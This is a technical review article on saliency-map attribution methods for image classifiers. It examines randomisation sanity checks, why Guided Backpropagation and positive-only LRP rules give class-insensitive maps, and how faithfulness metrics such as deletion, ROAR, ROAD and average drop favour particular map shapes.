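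Their other objection is that scrambling from the top down leaves the lower layers with their learned weights until the last step. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no higher layer can, and a faithful map must leave the grass dark both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues' theorem covers two equally large groups of signals with random weights, one group at least ten times as strong as the other. When the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, scrambling one layer can leave even the class scores largely unchanged. Some similarity between the maps before and after scrambling is therefore correct, and a map that changes more than the network does is wrong.

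This is a good reason to distrust the intermediate steps. It is a weaker defence of methods whose maps stay similar after the last step, as Guided Backpropagation's did on the X-rays, because by then no learned layer remains to explain the similarity. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a map should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether it does, not to rank methods by how much.

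### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these flaws in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first randomised the layers from the bottom up instead of the top down. All the methods they tested did better, including Guided Backpropagation, and the differences between methods shrank. Both orders end with the same fully random network, so the order matters only for tests that include the intermediate steps.

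They then reduced the noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. Gradient-based methods lost some of their advantage, while Guided Backpropagation's scores barely changed, which fits Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise explains only a minor part of the gap, or averaging over 50 copies does not remove enough of the noise.

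Their second repair drops similarity altogether. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights become random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map of the random network. The idea is that a network that has learned nothing should give a less orderly map. On this measure Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. But entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so two maps can highlight entirely different objects and have the same entropy. A control method that assigned scores at random sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, by small margins. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable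 the tests themselves were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The repaired versions usually scored higher than the original, but none above 0.74.

Hedström and colleagues found that all the methods they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree when they randomised the weights, and they count that as a pass on the yes-or-no question. Adebayo and colleagues expected a substantial change, and judged that Guided Backpropagation failed. A yes-or-no test still needs a threshold, and if any change is enough to pass, few methods other than an edge detector will fail.

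Papers from 2026 continue to use the test, in versions that differ in what they scramble and how they compare:

- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambles only the last three layers of a network called VGG16 and scores the change with SSIM. It acknowledges the published criticisms and treats the result as a complementary check, but both of Binder and colleagues' objections apply to it.
- *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten layers chosen at random and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation. By that formula, a map whose signs have all flipped has not changed.
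- *Playing the network backward* (2026) scrambles every layer and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' results. It uses HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values, which still ignores signs and still falls when a map is noisy.

A medical-imaging paper, *qZACH-ViT* (2026), shows how much the choice of measure can matter. After full scrambling, the maps built into its model overlapped with the originals by only 0.109 in the top 10% of image patches, where chance would give 0.10, and the rank correlation was negative. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure of the randomisation test. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values, because they share a large average brightness. Two unrelated maps that each vary by about 20% around the same average have a cosine similarity of $1/(1 + 0.2^2) = 0.96$.

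### What a pass and a fail show

A failed test is informative if the tester scrambles all the weights, keeps the signs where they carry meaning, leaves out pixels that are zero by construction, and uses a task in which the trained network should rely on something that a random network would not single out. If the two maps still match, the method cannot answer questions about what the network learned in that task. This result does not automatically extend to other tasks. Guided Backpropagation's maps distinguished the espresso from the baboon, but its X-ray maps gave no information about the trained network. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that conclusions from images did not carry over directly to text. Auditors should therefore run the test on the model and the kind of image they are concerned with.

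Passing a randomisation test establishes much less than failing one. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that always explained the wrong class would pass because its maps would change with the weights, but the maps would still give the wrong reasons for the network's prediction.

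## How can a method draw a sharp picture that ignores the model's decision?

Adebayo and colleagues found that some very sharp maps barely depend on a network's upper layers. This happens because of how the methods carry a class score back to the pixels. Many use modified backpropagation, which replaces the true gradient with another rule. Some rules discard negative scores at each ReLU, and others distribute scores according to positive contributions alone. Both make maps cleaner but reduce the influence of the class. Multiplying a map by the photograph also sharpens it, partly by adding the photograph's own edges.

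### Guided Backpropagation and the recovered photograph

When a network classifies an image, each ReLU unit receives an input $y$ and is active if $y$ is positive. In the backward pass, the unit receives a number $R$ from the layer above. In ordinary backpropagation, $R$ is the rate at which the class score changes with the unit's output. The plain gradient, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation differ only in when a unit passes on $R$ instead of zero.

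| Method | Passes $R$ on if | $y=2,\ R=3$ | $y=2,\ R=-3$ | $y=-2,\ R=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $y > 0$ | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | $R > 0$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | $y > 0$ and $R > 0$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that Guided Backpropagation mostly redraws the input. *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) still describes it as a way to keep only the evidence for a class by dropping negative values.

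"A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations" analyses a three-layer network consisting of an input image, a layer of convolutional filters followed by ReLUs, and a layer of weights that combines the filter outputs into class scores. All the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. With enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map for any class is approximately the image itself, while the plain gradient map is approximately random noise.

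The argument works patch by patch. Let $u$ be a patch of the image, $w_i$ the filters and $v_i$ the weights that connect their outputs at that patch to the class score. The two methods return

$$\sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot u>0} v_i\,w_i \quad\text{(gradient)}, \qquad \sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot u>0} \max(v_i,0)\,w_i \quad\text{(Guided Backpropagation)}$$

Only filters with $w_i \cdot u > 0$ are active, so all of them point to the same side as the patch. Their sideways components cancel on average, and what remains points along the patch. In Guided Backpropagation the multipliers are never negative, so the sum is close to

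$$\frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

where $N$ is the number of filters and $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. This is a rescaled copy of the patch. In the plain gradient, $v_i$ is negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. The class affects the map only through the $v_i$, and their positive parts have the same average for every class.

An example with six filters shows how Guided Backpropagation can make the results for two classes more alike. The patch has two pixels, $(1, 0)$, and the filters have length 1 and point in directions 60 degrees apart, starting at 0. The active filters point at 0, 60 and 300 degrees. Their weights are 1, 1 and −1 for one class, and 1, −1 and 1 for another. The plain gradients are $(1, 1.73)$ and $(1, -1.73)$, which are 120 degrees apart. Guided Backpropagation returns $(1.5, 0.87)$ and $(1.5, -0.87)$, which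 are 60 degrees apart and closer to the patch's direction. With random filters, the angle between the two classes' Guided Backpropagation results shrinks towards zero as the number of filters grows.

If the patches all have the same norm (roughly, the same overall brightness), putting them back in place gives the whole image. Otherwise, dividing by $\lVert u \rVert$ makes faint patches too strong.

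DeconvNet discards negative weights but includes the inactive filters, which point away from the patch, so the average over filters is zero and the result is noise. A max-pooling layer changes this by keeping only the largest output in each small region and, on the way back, giving a score only to that output. The largest output nearly always comes from an active filter, so pooling mostly excludes the inactive ones. Nie and colleagues suggest that the texture-like artifacts in DeconvNet maps arise because this exclusion is imperfect.

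The number of filters needed grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of weights in a filter and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For a 3 by 3 colour filter, $d$ is 27, and an error below 0.1 requires on the order of a thousand filters. This is an upper bound, and recognisable pictures need far fewer. In an experiment with 7 by 7 filters, 256 were enough to reproduce a cat, although the formula gives about 15,000.

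Small filters matter because they keep $d$ small. When each hidden unit was connected to the whole image, 4,096 units gave only noise. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 units, the picture was worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The theorem does not apply directly to trained weights, because they are not random. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network produces a partial copy of the input image. Its first-layer filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and higher convolutional layers remove more of the background. To explain why the result is nearly the same for every class, they compared two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The two units' weights had very similar distributions, so the researchers infer that maps traced back from any unit in that layer would look alike. This inference is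 the weakest step in their argument, because two units can have the same weights in a different arrangement and respond to different things.

The experiments are more convincing. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into a randomly initialised VGG-16, starting with the layers nearest the input. The Guided Backpropagation map lost more background with each convolutional layer, but hardly changed when they loaded the fully connected layers, which turn the detected features into class scores. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

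So a Guided Backpropagation map does reflect the network, because it shows which patches get through the convolutional layers. This may be why it could distinguish the espresso from the baboon in Yona and Greenfeld's test. Scrambling the lower layers should therefore change the map, since a random network returns the whole photograph rather than the outline of the object. Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost no change even when they scrambled those layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed that a bug in the code behind that result had kept the maps identical when the early layers were scrambled, so the published result for a fully random network is unreliable. When Sixt and colleagues scrambled the last layer in their own tests, the maps still did not change.

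Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the theorem to random weights that have no preferred direction but need not be normally distributed, and to a wider group of rules that includes positive-only sharing. When they set most of the upper layers' weights to zero instead of scrambling them, the maps lost much of their content, so the maps do respond to some changes in the weights. They conclude that such a map shows which input information a network uses, rather than how important each pixel is. On that reading, a map could show that a network has discarded the background, but not why the network chose one class over another.

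*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists high resolution as a main strength of both DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation, but warns that neither distinguishes between classes. Guided Backpropagation is still used in medicine, for example on heart recordings in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025). Nie and colleagues' argument does not require two-dimensional input, so a map of a heartbeat might largely retrace the waveform.

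### Rules that pass back only positive scores

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) has several rules for dividing a unit's score among the units below it. Suppose three units contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit above them, for a total of 2. For each point of that unit's score, the plain LRP rule gives the three units 1.5, 0.5 and −1. In networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, this rule produces the same map as gradient times input. The positive-only rule, $z^+$, leaves out the negative contribution and gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and a common version of LRP all use the positive-only rule.

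Sharing scores across one layer amounts to multiplying them by a matrix of shares. If $v$ holds the scores at the top, the map is

$$r = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, v$$

and no entry in any of these matrices is negative. Sixt and colleagues proved that such a product approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^{T}$, as the number of layers grows. Multiplying this matrix by $v$ gives $(\gamma^T v)\,c$, so the map is always the same picture $c$, and the scores at the top can only change its size or flip its sign. Stretching the map to full brightness then removes the difference in size.

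Suppose that every layer shares out scores by the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that two classes start with the scores $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. After one layer they have become $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, and after two layers $(0.52, 0.48)$ and $(0.48, 0.52)$. After five they are $(0.50016, 0.49984)$ and $(0.49984, 0.50016)$, which differ by only 0.00032 in each entry. Negative entries can prevent this. A matrix with rows $(0.6, -0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ only rotates the vectors, so the two classes stay at right angles after any number of layers.

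The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another matrix replaces each column with a mixture of the old columns in positive amounts. These mixtures lie between the old columns, so the widest angle can't grow and its cosine must rise towards some limit. That limit must be 1, because otherwise the cosine would keep growing by at least a fixed factor and eventually exceed 1. The theorem assumes that the matrices themselves converge, and it excludes limits with a column of zeros or two columns at right angles.

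Real networks have a fixed number of layers, so the speed of the collapse matters as much as the limit. In a simulation with matrices shaped like VGG-16's, non-negative random matrices collapsed to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven steps. Convolutions can slow the collapse because they do not mix distant positions in the image.

Sixt and colleagues then tested trained networks on 200 images. They replaced the network's output scores with two unrelated random vectors, propagated each back through the network, and measured the cosine similarity of the results. The similarity was at least 0.99 for every method except plain LRP and DeepLIFT. These methods included Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution, DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and positive-only LRP. Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, and the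 two were nearly identical for these same methods. For the others, the SSIM similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8.

The matrix theorem covers only some of these methods. DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad drop scores based on the scores' own values, so their backward pass is not a fixed chain of matrices. The evidence for collapse is mainly experimental for these three methods and for PatternAttribution.

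DeepLIFT compares the network's response to an image with its response to a reference image. It tracks positive and negative scores separately, but negative weights move scores from one group to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT collapsed as well, which is good evidence that negative values prevent the collapse.

LRP's $\alpha\beta$ rule controls how much negative values count by multiplying positive shares by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule. The common choice of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ still collapsed. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, the collapse was weaker on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier. Someone who chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by how the maps look would therefore tend to pick values that leave the class almost no influence. The noisier maps aren't necessarily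 faithful, though, because the tests show only that the class can affect them.

Collapse had gone unexplained partly because standard datasets usually show one class per image, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already noted that LRP maps did not depend on the class. It attributed this to the pattern of active ReLUs and pooling choices, but Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation. The plain gradient depends on the same pattern, yet its maps change with the class.

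The 2018 paper's remedy was to subtract a map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. In the two-class example, this leaves $(0.00032, -0.00032)$, a tiny remainder that would look like a clear answer if it were stretched to full brightness.

### The case for composite rules

A better remedy for LRP users is to apply different rules in different layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a composite that combines the strengths of two rules by using the plain rule in the fully connected layers and the $\alpha\beta$ rule in the convolutional ones. Other composites use the $\gamma$ rule, which multiplies positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ before sharing. With contributions of 3, 1 and −2 and a $\gamma$ of 0.25, the shares are 1.25, 0.42 and −0.67. Negative evidence still counts, but less than under the plain rule.

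The case for composites is partly about how their maps look. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) recommends trying one because its maps are "much more interpretable". But the maps in that paper also vary with the class. For a network that estimates age, they show baldness as evidence for the 0–2 and over-60 groups and against the 25–32 group. Positive-only LRP could not have shown evidence against a group, yet *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) lists the method's purely positive maps as an advantage, along with having no parameter to set.

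*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) offers stronger support. It arranged images of different classes in a grid and checked whether the map for a class highlighted the cell containing that class. An established LRP configuration did better than every other method, and composites with a high $\gamma$ also located the right cell well.

Sixt and colleagues had also tested composites. On VGG-16, scrambling the weights changed the composite maps, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or darker. The plain rule in the upper layers can direct more of the score to one region, but once the positive-only rule takes over, the upper layers can't change which details light up within that region. This suggests that a map can highlight the right cell of a grid without showing whether the network used an animal's ears or its fur.

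On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent the collapse. This network averages over all positions just before its output layer, so the backward pass gives every position the same scores. The last convolutional layers then mix these scores over a grid of only 7 by 7 positions.

Avoiding positive-only rules does not always make maps messier. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) planted known signals in artificial networks of connected nodes. Where the signal had a clear structure, the $\gamma$ rule and a stabilised version of the plain rule put about 93% to 98% of the score on the right nodes. They did better than the $\alpha\beta$ and positive-only rules, and for one type of signal their maps were also substantially sharper. When the signal was sparse, no rule exceeded about 23%. These were graph networks, so the result may not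 carry over to photographs.

### Multiplication by the input

Multiplying a map by the input can add sharp edges without any modified rule. Take a row of three black pixels and three white ones, coded 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and a network that adds up the six values and doubles the total. The gradient is 2 everywhere, but gradient times input is

0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2

The map has a sharp edge in the middle, although the network treats all six pixels alike. Now code black as 1 and white as 0, and adjust the network so that it gives the same output for every picture. The gradient becomes −2 everywhere, and the product is

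−2, −2, −2, 0, 0, 0

If the display shows absolute values, the black half becomes bright and the white half, now coded as zero, disappears, although neither the picture nor the output has changed.

Smilkov and colleagues accept that multiplying makes sense for measuring contributions to a total, as with the investor's two funds. But the product measures contributions relative to an image in which every pixel is zero, so its meaning depends on what zero stands for, and the outlines it shows are not evidence that the network looked for outlines.

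Several modified backpropagation methods also end by multiplying by the input. When Zheng and colleagues left out the final step, the maps from Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition looked very similar, so some of the visible difference between these methods comes from that step.

### RectGrad

RectGrad, short for Rectified Gradient, discards scores by size as well as sign and then multiplies by the input. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, introduced it to remove specks, which they blamed on irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. Let $a_i$ be the activity of a unit and $R_i$ the score that reaches it from above. RectGrad passes the score on only if the product of the two exceeds a threshold:

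$$R_i^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} R_i & \text{if } a_i R_i > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the input layer, it multiplies the result by the image and sets negative values to zero. With $\tau = 0$, the output is Guided Backpropagation times input, with negative values set to zero.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the rule with the function $a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ at the point $(3, 2, 1, 0)$, where the four units contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, RectGrad keeps the second. It drops the third, which affected the output most, because its contribution is negative. Kim and colleagues intended this because they wanted the evidence for the chosen class.

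They set $\tau$ separately in each layer, at a chosen percentile $q$ of the products. The maps barely changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activities are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero. Above the 95th percentile, a butterfly's map shrank to the spots on its wings. They used the 98th percentile for most comparisons, which lets only the top 2% of units in each layer pass.

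The RectGrad paper claimed that the method kept the sharpness of Guided Backpropagation but was sensitive to the class. It argued in part that Nie and colleagues' proof did not apply, because the products $a_i R_i$ are not normally distributed and the threshold varies between layers. This means only that the proof does not settle how RectGrad behaves. A later theorem by Zheng and colleagues does cover RectGrad's rule.

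Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they altered images slightly so that an ImageNet classifier changed its prediction, then compared the maps before and after. RectGrad's maps often changed substantially and seemed to fit the new labels. In some cases they hardly changed, but neither did the other methods' maps.

A year later, Sixt and colleagues included RectGrad in their tests, also at the 98th percentile, and it failed. Its maps stayed nearly the same when the researchers used it to explain a random class or scrambled the model's later layers.

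The two conclusions come from different tests. Altering the image changes the predicted class, but it also changes the activity of units throughout the network. RectGrad depends directly on those activities, and because its threshold is so high, small shifts can alter which units pass. Its maps could therefore change even if the class had no influence on them. Nie and colleagues had used the same kind of test on Guided Backpropagation, where it was more informative because the maps did not change. Sixt and colleagues kept the image and network fixed and changed only the class, so any difference between the maps had to come from the class.

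Their SSIM scores may exaggerate RectGrad's failure. Most of a RectGrad map is black at this threshold, and SSIM gives two black windows a perfect score. But RectGrad also failed the cosine test, which is less open to this objection because zeros add nothing to a cosine. The two papers also used different networks, but that is a less likely explanation because RectGrad failed on more than one network.

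Kim and colleagues also tested the maps by retraining. They removed the pixels each method ranked highest, trained new networks on the altered images and averaged their accuracy over several amounts of removal. A lower score means the method found more useful pixels. RectGrad scored 0.5385, just ahead of gradient times input at 0.5408, while random removal scored 0.5562. RectGrad's lead was larger when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead. These results are compatible with the later failure, because a method can find pixels that are useful for recognising objects and still draw almost the same map for "cat" and "dog".

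## Do sharper maps score worse on tests of faithfulness?

Other sharp methods besides RectGrad also have mixed results. In published comparisons, crisp maps do not consistently score better or worse than diffuse ones. One reason is that nearly every faithfulness test favours maps of a particular shape, whether or not they represent the network accurately.

### Deletion and insertion

Both tests remove or restore parts of an image in the map's order of importance and track the class probability. Suppose an image has four regions, and a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 when all four are blank. Region A adds 0.5, B adds 0.2, C adds 0.1 and D adds nothing, so the probability for the full image is 0.9. One map ranks the regions correctly as A, B, C, D, and another ranks them B, D, A, C.

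| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map, deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Wrong map, deletion | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Correct map, insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Wrong map, insertion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

A good map has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. The example works because the contributions are additive. If either of two eyes were enough to identify a cat, removing one would not change the model's output, and a map that correctly ranked both eyes first would get little credit for the first removal.

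Both tests also rely on the network's output being meaningful when parts of an image are removed. If the network was not trained on such images, its confidence may fall because the images are unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing.

Average drop is a related score that multiplies the image by the map instead of removing pixels in order. The image stays visible where the map is bright and goes black where the map is dark. The score is the percentage fall in the class probability, and a smaller fall counts as better. If four pixels contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the class probability, each in proportion to its brightness, an exact map scaled to a maximum of 1 is (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25). This map leaves a probability of 0.75, a drop of 25%. Squaring the map makes it sparser without changing the order of the pixels, but raises the drop to 37.5%. A map of all ones has a drop of zero,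 even though it contains no information about the network.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed this on real networks in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. They used a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM, whose map is 1 everywhere except at one corner pixel. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.38%, while the real methods ranged from 8.61% to 32.99%.

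### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) designed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to deal with the problem of holes. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels from each image.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

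Lower accuracy counts as a better score because it suggests that the map found the useful pixels. The new network was trained on images with holes, so the holes alone are less likely to explain a fall in accuracy. ROAR requires training a new network for every method and every share of pixels removed. It also scores a method as a whole, so it can't be used to evaluate an individual map.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The new network's accuracy depends on how much information about the label is left in the images, which may differ from what the original network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with an image of two random black or white pixels, where the label is the colour of the first. Half of the time the map marks the first pixel as the one the model relies on, and half of the time it marks the second. After the marked pixel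 is removed, a new network can reach 75% accuracy. If every map instead highlights the first pixel, accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance, so the ROAR score improves even though the map no longer contains any information about the model.

The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, choosing the pixels without using any network. When they removed scattered random pixels, the retrained network learned to work around the gaps and still reached 71% accuracy. When they removed a single random rectangle, accuracy fell to 28%, because the network can't recover a feature such as the bird's head when a solid block covers it.

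They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods slightly before running ROAR. In 76 of 81 comparisons, covering three datasets, the blurred maps scored better. A second kind of smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the largest value nearby, helped in 74 of 81. Neither operation consults the network, so neither can add information about it. In symbols, if $Z$ stands for the model and the explanation method, $A$ for the map and $\tilde{A}$ for the smoothed map, then for a given image $X$

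$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another.

This doesn't prove that smoothing makes a map less faithful. ROAR uses only the top-ranked pixels, and smoothing may bring out information already in the map by suppressing noise that had put the wrong pixels on top. But the random rectangles show that shape alone can also produce a large gain, so a better ROAR score after smoothing could have either cause.

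ROAD ("remove and debias"), introduced by Rong and colleagues in 2022, tries to correct another flaw. In ROAR, the outline of the hole can reveal the class, since a bird-shaped hole still looks like a bird. ROAD fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. In the version that Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) use in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, it compares two orders of removal without retraining:

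$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big(f(x_{\text{least},k}) - f(x_{\text{most},k})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the class probability and $K$ is a set of removal shares, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. At each share, one image has lost its least important pixels and the other its most important. ROAD depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so when Domeniconi and colleagues raised a map to the power of one eighth, it looked much broader but its ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Smooth maps still have an advantage under ROAD. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

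### Planted features

Researchers can test a map by planting a feature in the images and checking whether the map highlights it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) reassigned the labels of images and added cues that matched the new labels, so that a network could become accurate only by using the cues. High accuracy then proves that the network relies on a cue, but not that it uses all of it. If the cue is a square, the network may need only one corner, and a map that highlights just that corner would be correct but still get a lower score.

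Two other designs control the network as well as the data. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) arranges images in a grid and cuts the connections between a class score and every cell but one, so any highlight in the disconnected cells is certainly wrong. This doesn't test the detail within the connected cell, where a crisp map and a diffuse one would differ most. *AttributionLab* (2023) sets the network's weights by hand, so what the network computes is known, but such networks are far simpler than those in use.

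Domeniconi and colleagues tested the scores by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers measured how closely maps from ten methods matched the shapes, then correlated that match with each score. Average drop had the lowest correlation.

The highest was for their own score, ARCC, which combines ROAD with coherency and complexity. Coherency measures how little the map changes when the method runs again on the masked image. Complexity is the map's average brightness, from 0 to 1.

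$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Reducing complexity from 0.5 to 0.1 raises ARCC from 0.66 to 0.82 when coherency is 0.9 and the ROAD score is 0.7. A sparser map can therefore score higher without ranking the pixels any better. Rewarding sparsity probably helped ARCC on the planted shapes, because many of them were very small and the correct maps were therefore sparse too. On *FunnyBirds*, a synthetic dataset that scores whole parts of a bird, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

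### Which maps does each test favour?

Tests that remove single pixels from an image without retraining the network tend to favour sparse, scattered maps. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) found in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* that gradient maps usually outperform other kinds on some of these scores, and that two deletion scores ranked random maps well on ResNet-50. This is probably because scattered black pixels disturb a network that has never seen them. ROAR has the opposite bias because it retrains the network, which learns to ignore scattered holes. The choice of whether to retrain could therefore determine whether a speckled gradient map scores better than a smooth Grad-CAM map.

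The order in which pixels are removed also biases the scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) removed pixels from small photographs, starting with either the most or the least important. When the least important pixels went first, a slow fall in the network's output counted as good, and the best scorers were an edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which gives edge-like maps. Such maps rank large areas of flat colour as least important, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

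| Score | Maps it tends to favour | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | Broad | More of the image stays visible |
| Deletion of single pixels | Sparse, scattered | Unfamiliar specks disturb the network |
| Deletion, least important first | Edge-like | Flat areas go first and contain little |
| ROAR and ROAD | Smooth, blob-like | Solid holes remove more evidence |
| ARCC | Sparse | One of its three parts rewards darkness |
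| Match with a planted feature | The shape of the marked area | A partial match loses marks even if the network uses only a part |

For this reason, *NObSP* (2026) removes whole regions rather than single pixels when it tests coarse maps. It also reports several scores with their known biases, and concludes that no single score is neutral between families of methods.

### The sign-language result

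Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) conclude in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* that sharper maps are less faithful. They trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which takes a plain average of the gradients across positions, and Grad-CAM++, which weights the gradients at each position separately. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Across 200 test images, the broader maps scored better on every measure.

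| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | not reported |
| Grad-CAM++, compact | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Grad-CAM, broader | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |

Ahmed and Syfullah say the network uses evidence from the whole hand, which the compact maps cut away. The average drop can't support this explanation. A compact map blacks out more of the image, so the network would probably lose more confidence even if the map ranked every pixel correctly.

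Deletion and insertion are better evidence than masking because they remove or restore the same number of pixels at each step for both methods. Grad-CAM still scores better on this network, but by much less. Grad-CAM++ achieves 78% of Grad-CAM's improvement over a random order on deletion, and 60% on insertion. Grad-CAM++'s near-total failure under masking therefore exaggerates the gap between the two methods.

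Sparsity may still affect the insertion score through ties. Both methods set negative totals to zero, and a map doesn't rank pixels that have the same value. If the compact maps contain more zeros, more of their pixel order is arbitrary. Once the test has restored the fingers, it may restore bits of background for the compact map while it is still restoring the hand for the broader one. Arbitrary orders can score surprisingly well or badly. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM, which gives nearly all pixels the same value, had an insertion score of 35.70 out of 100, compared with 19.56 for Grad-CAM.

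Poppi and colleagues ran the same two methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and six networks. Grad-CAM++ gave the broader maps, with an average brightness on ResNet-50 of 44% of the maximum, against 22% for Grad-CAM. It also scored better on average drop, deletion and insertion for all six networks. Grad-CAM did better in the sign-language study, but in both studies the method with the broader maps scored better.

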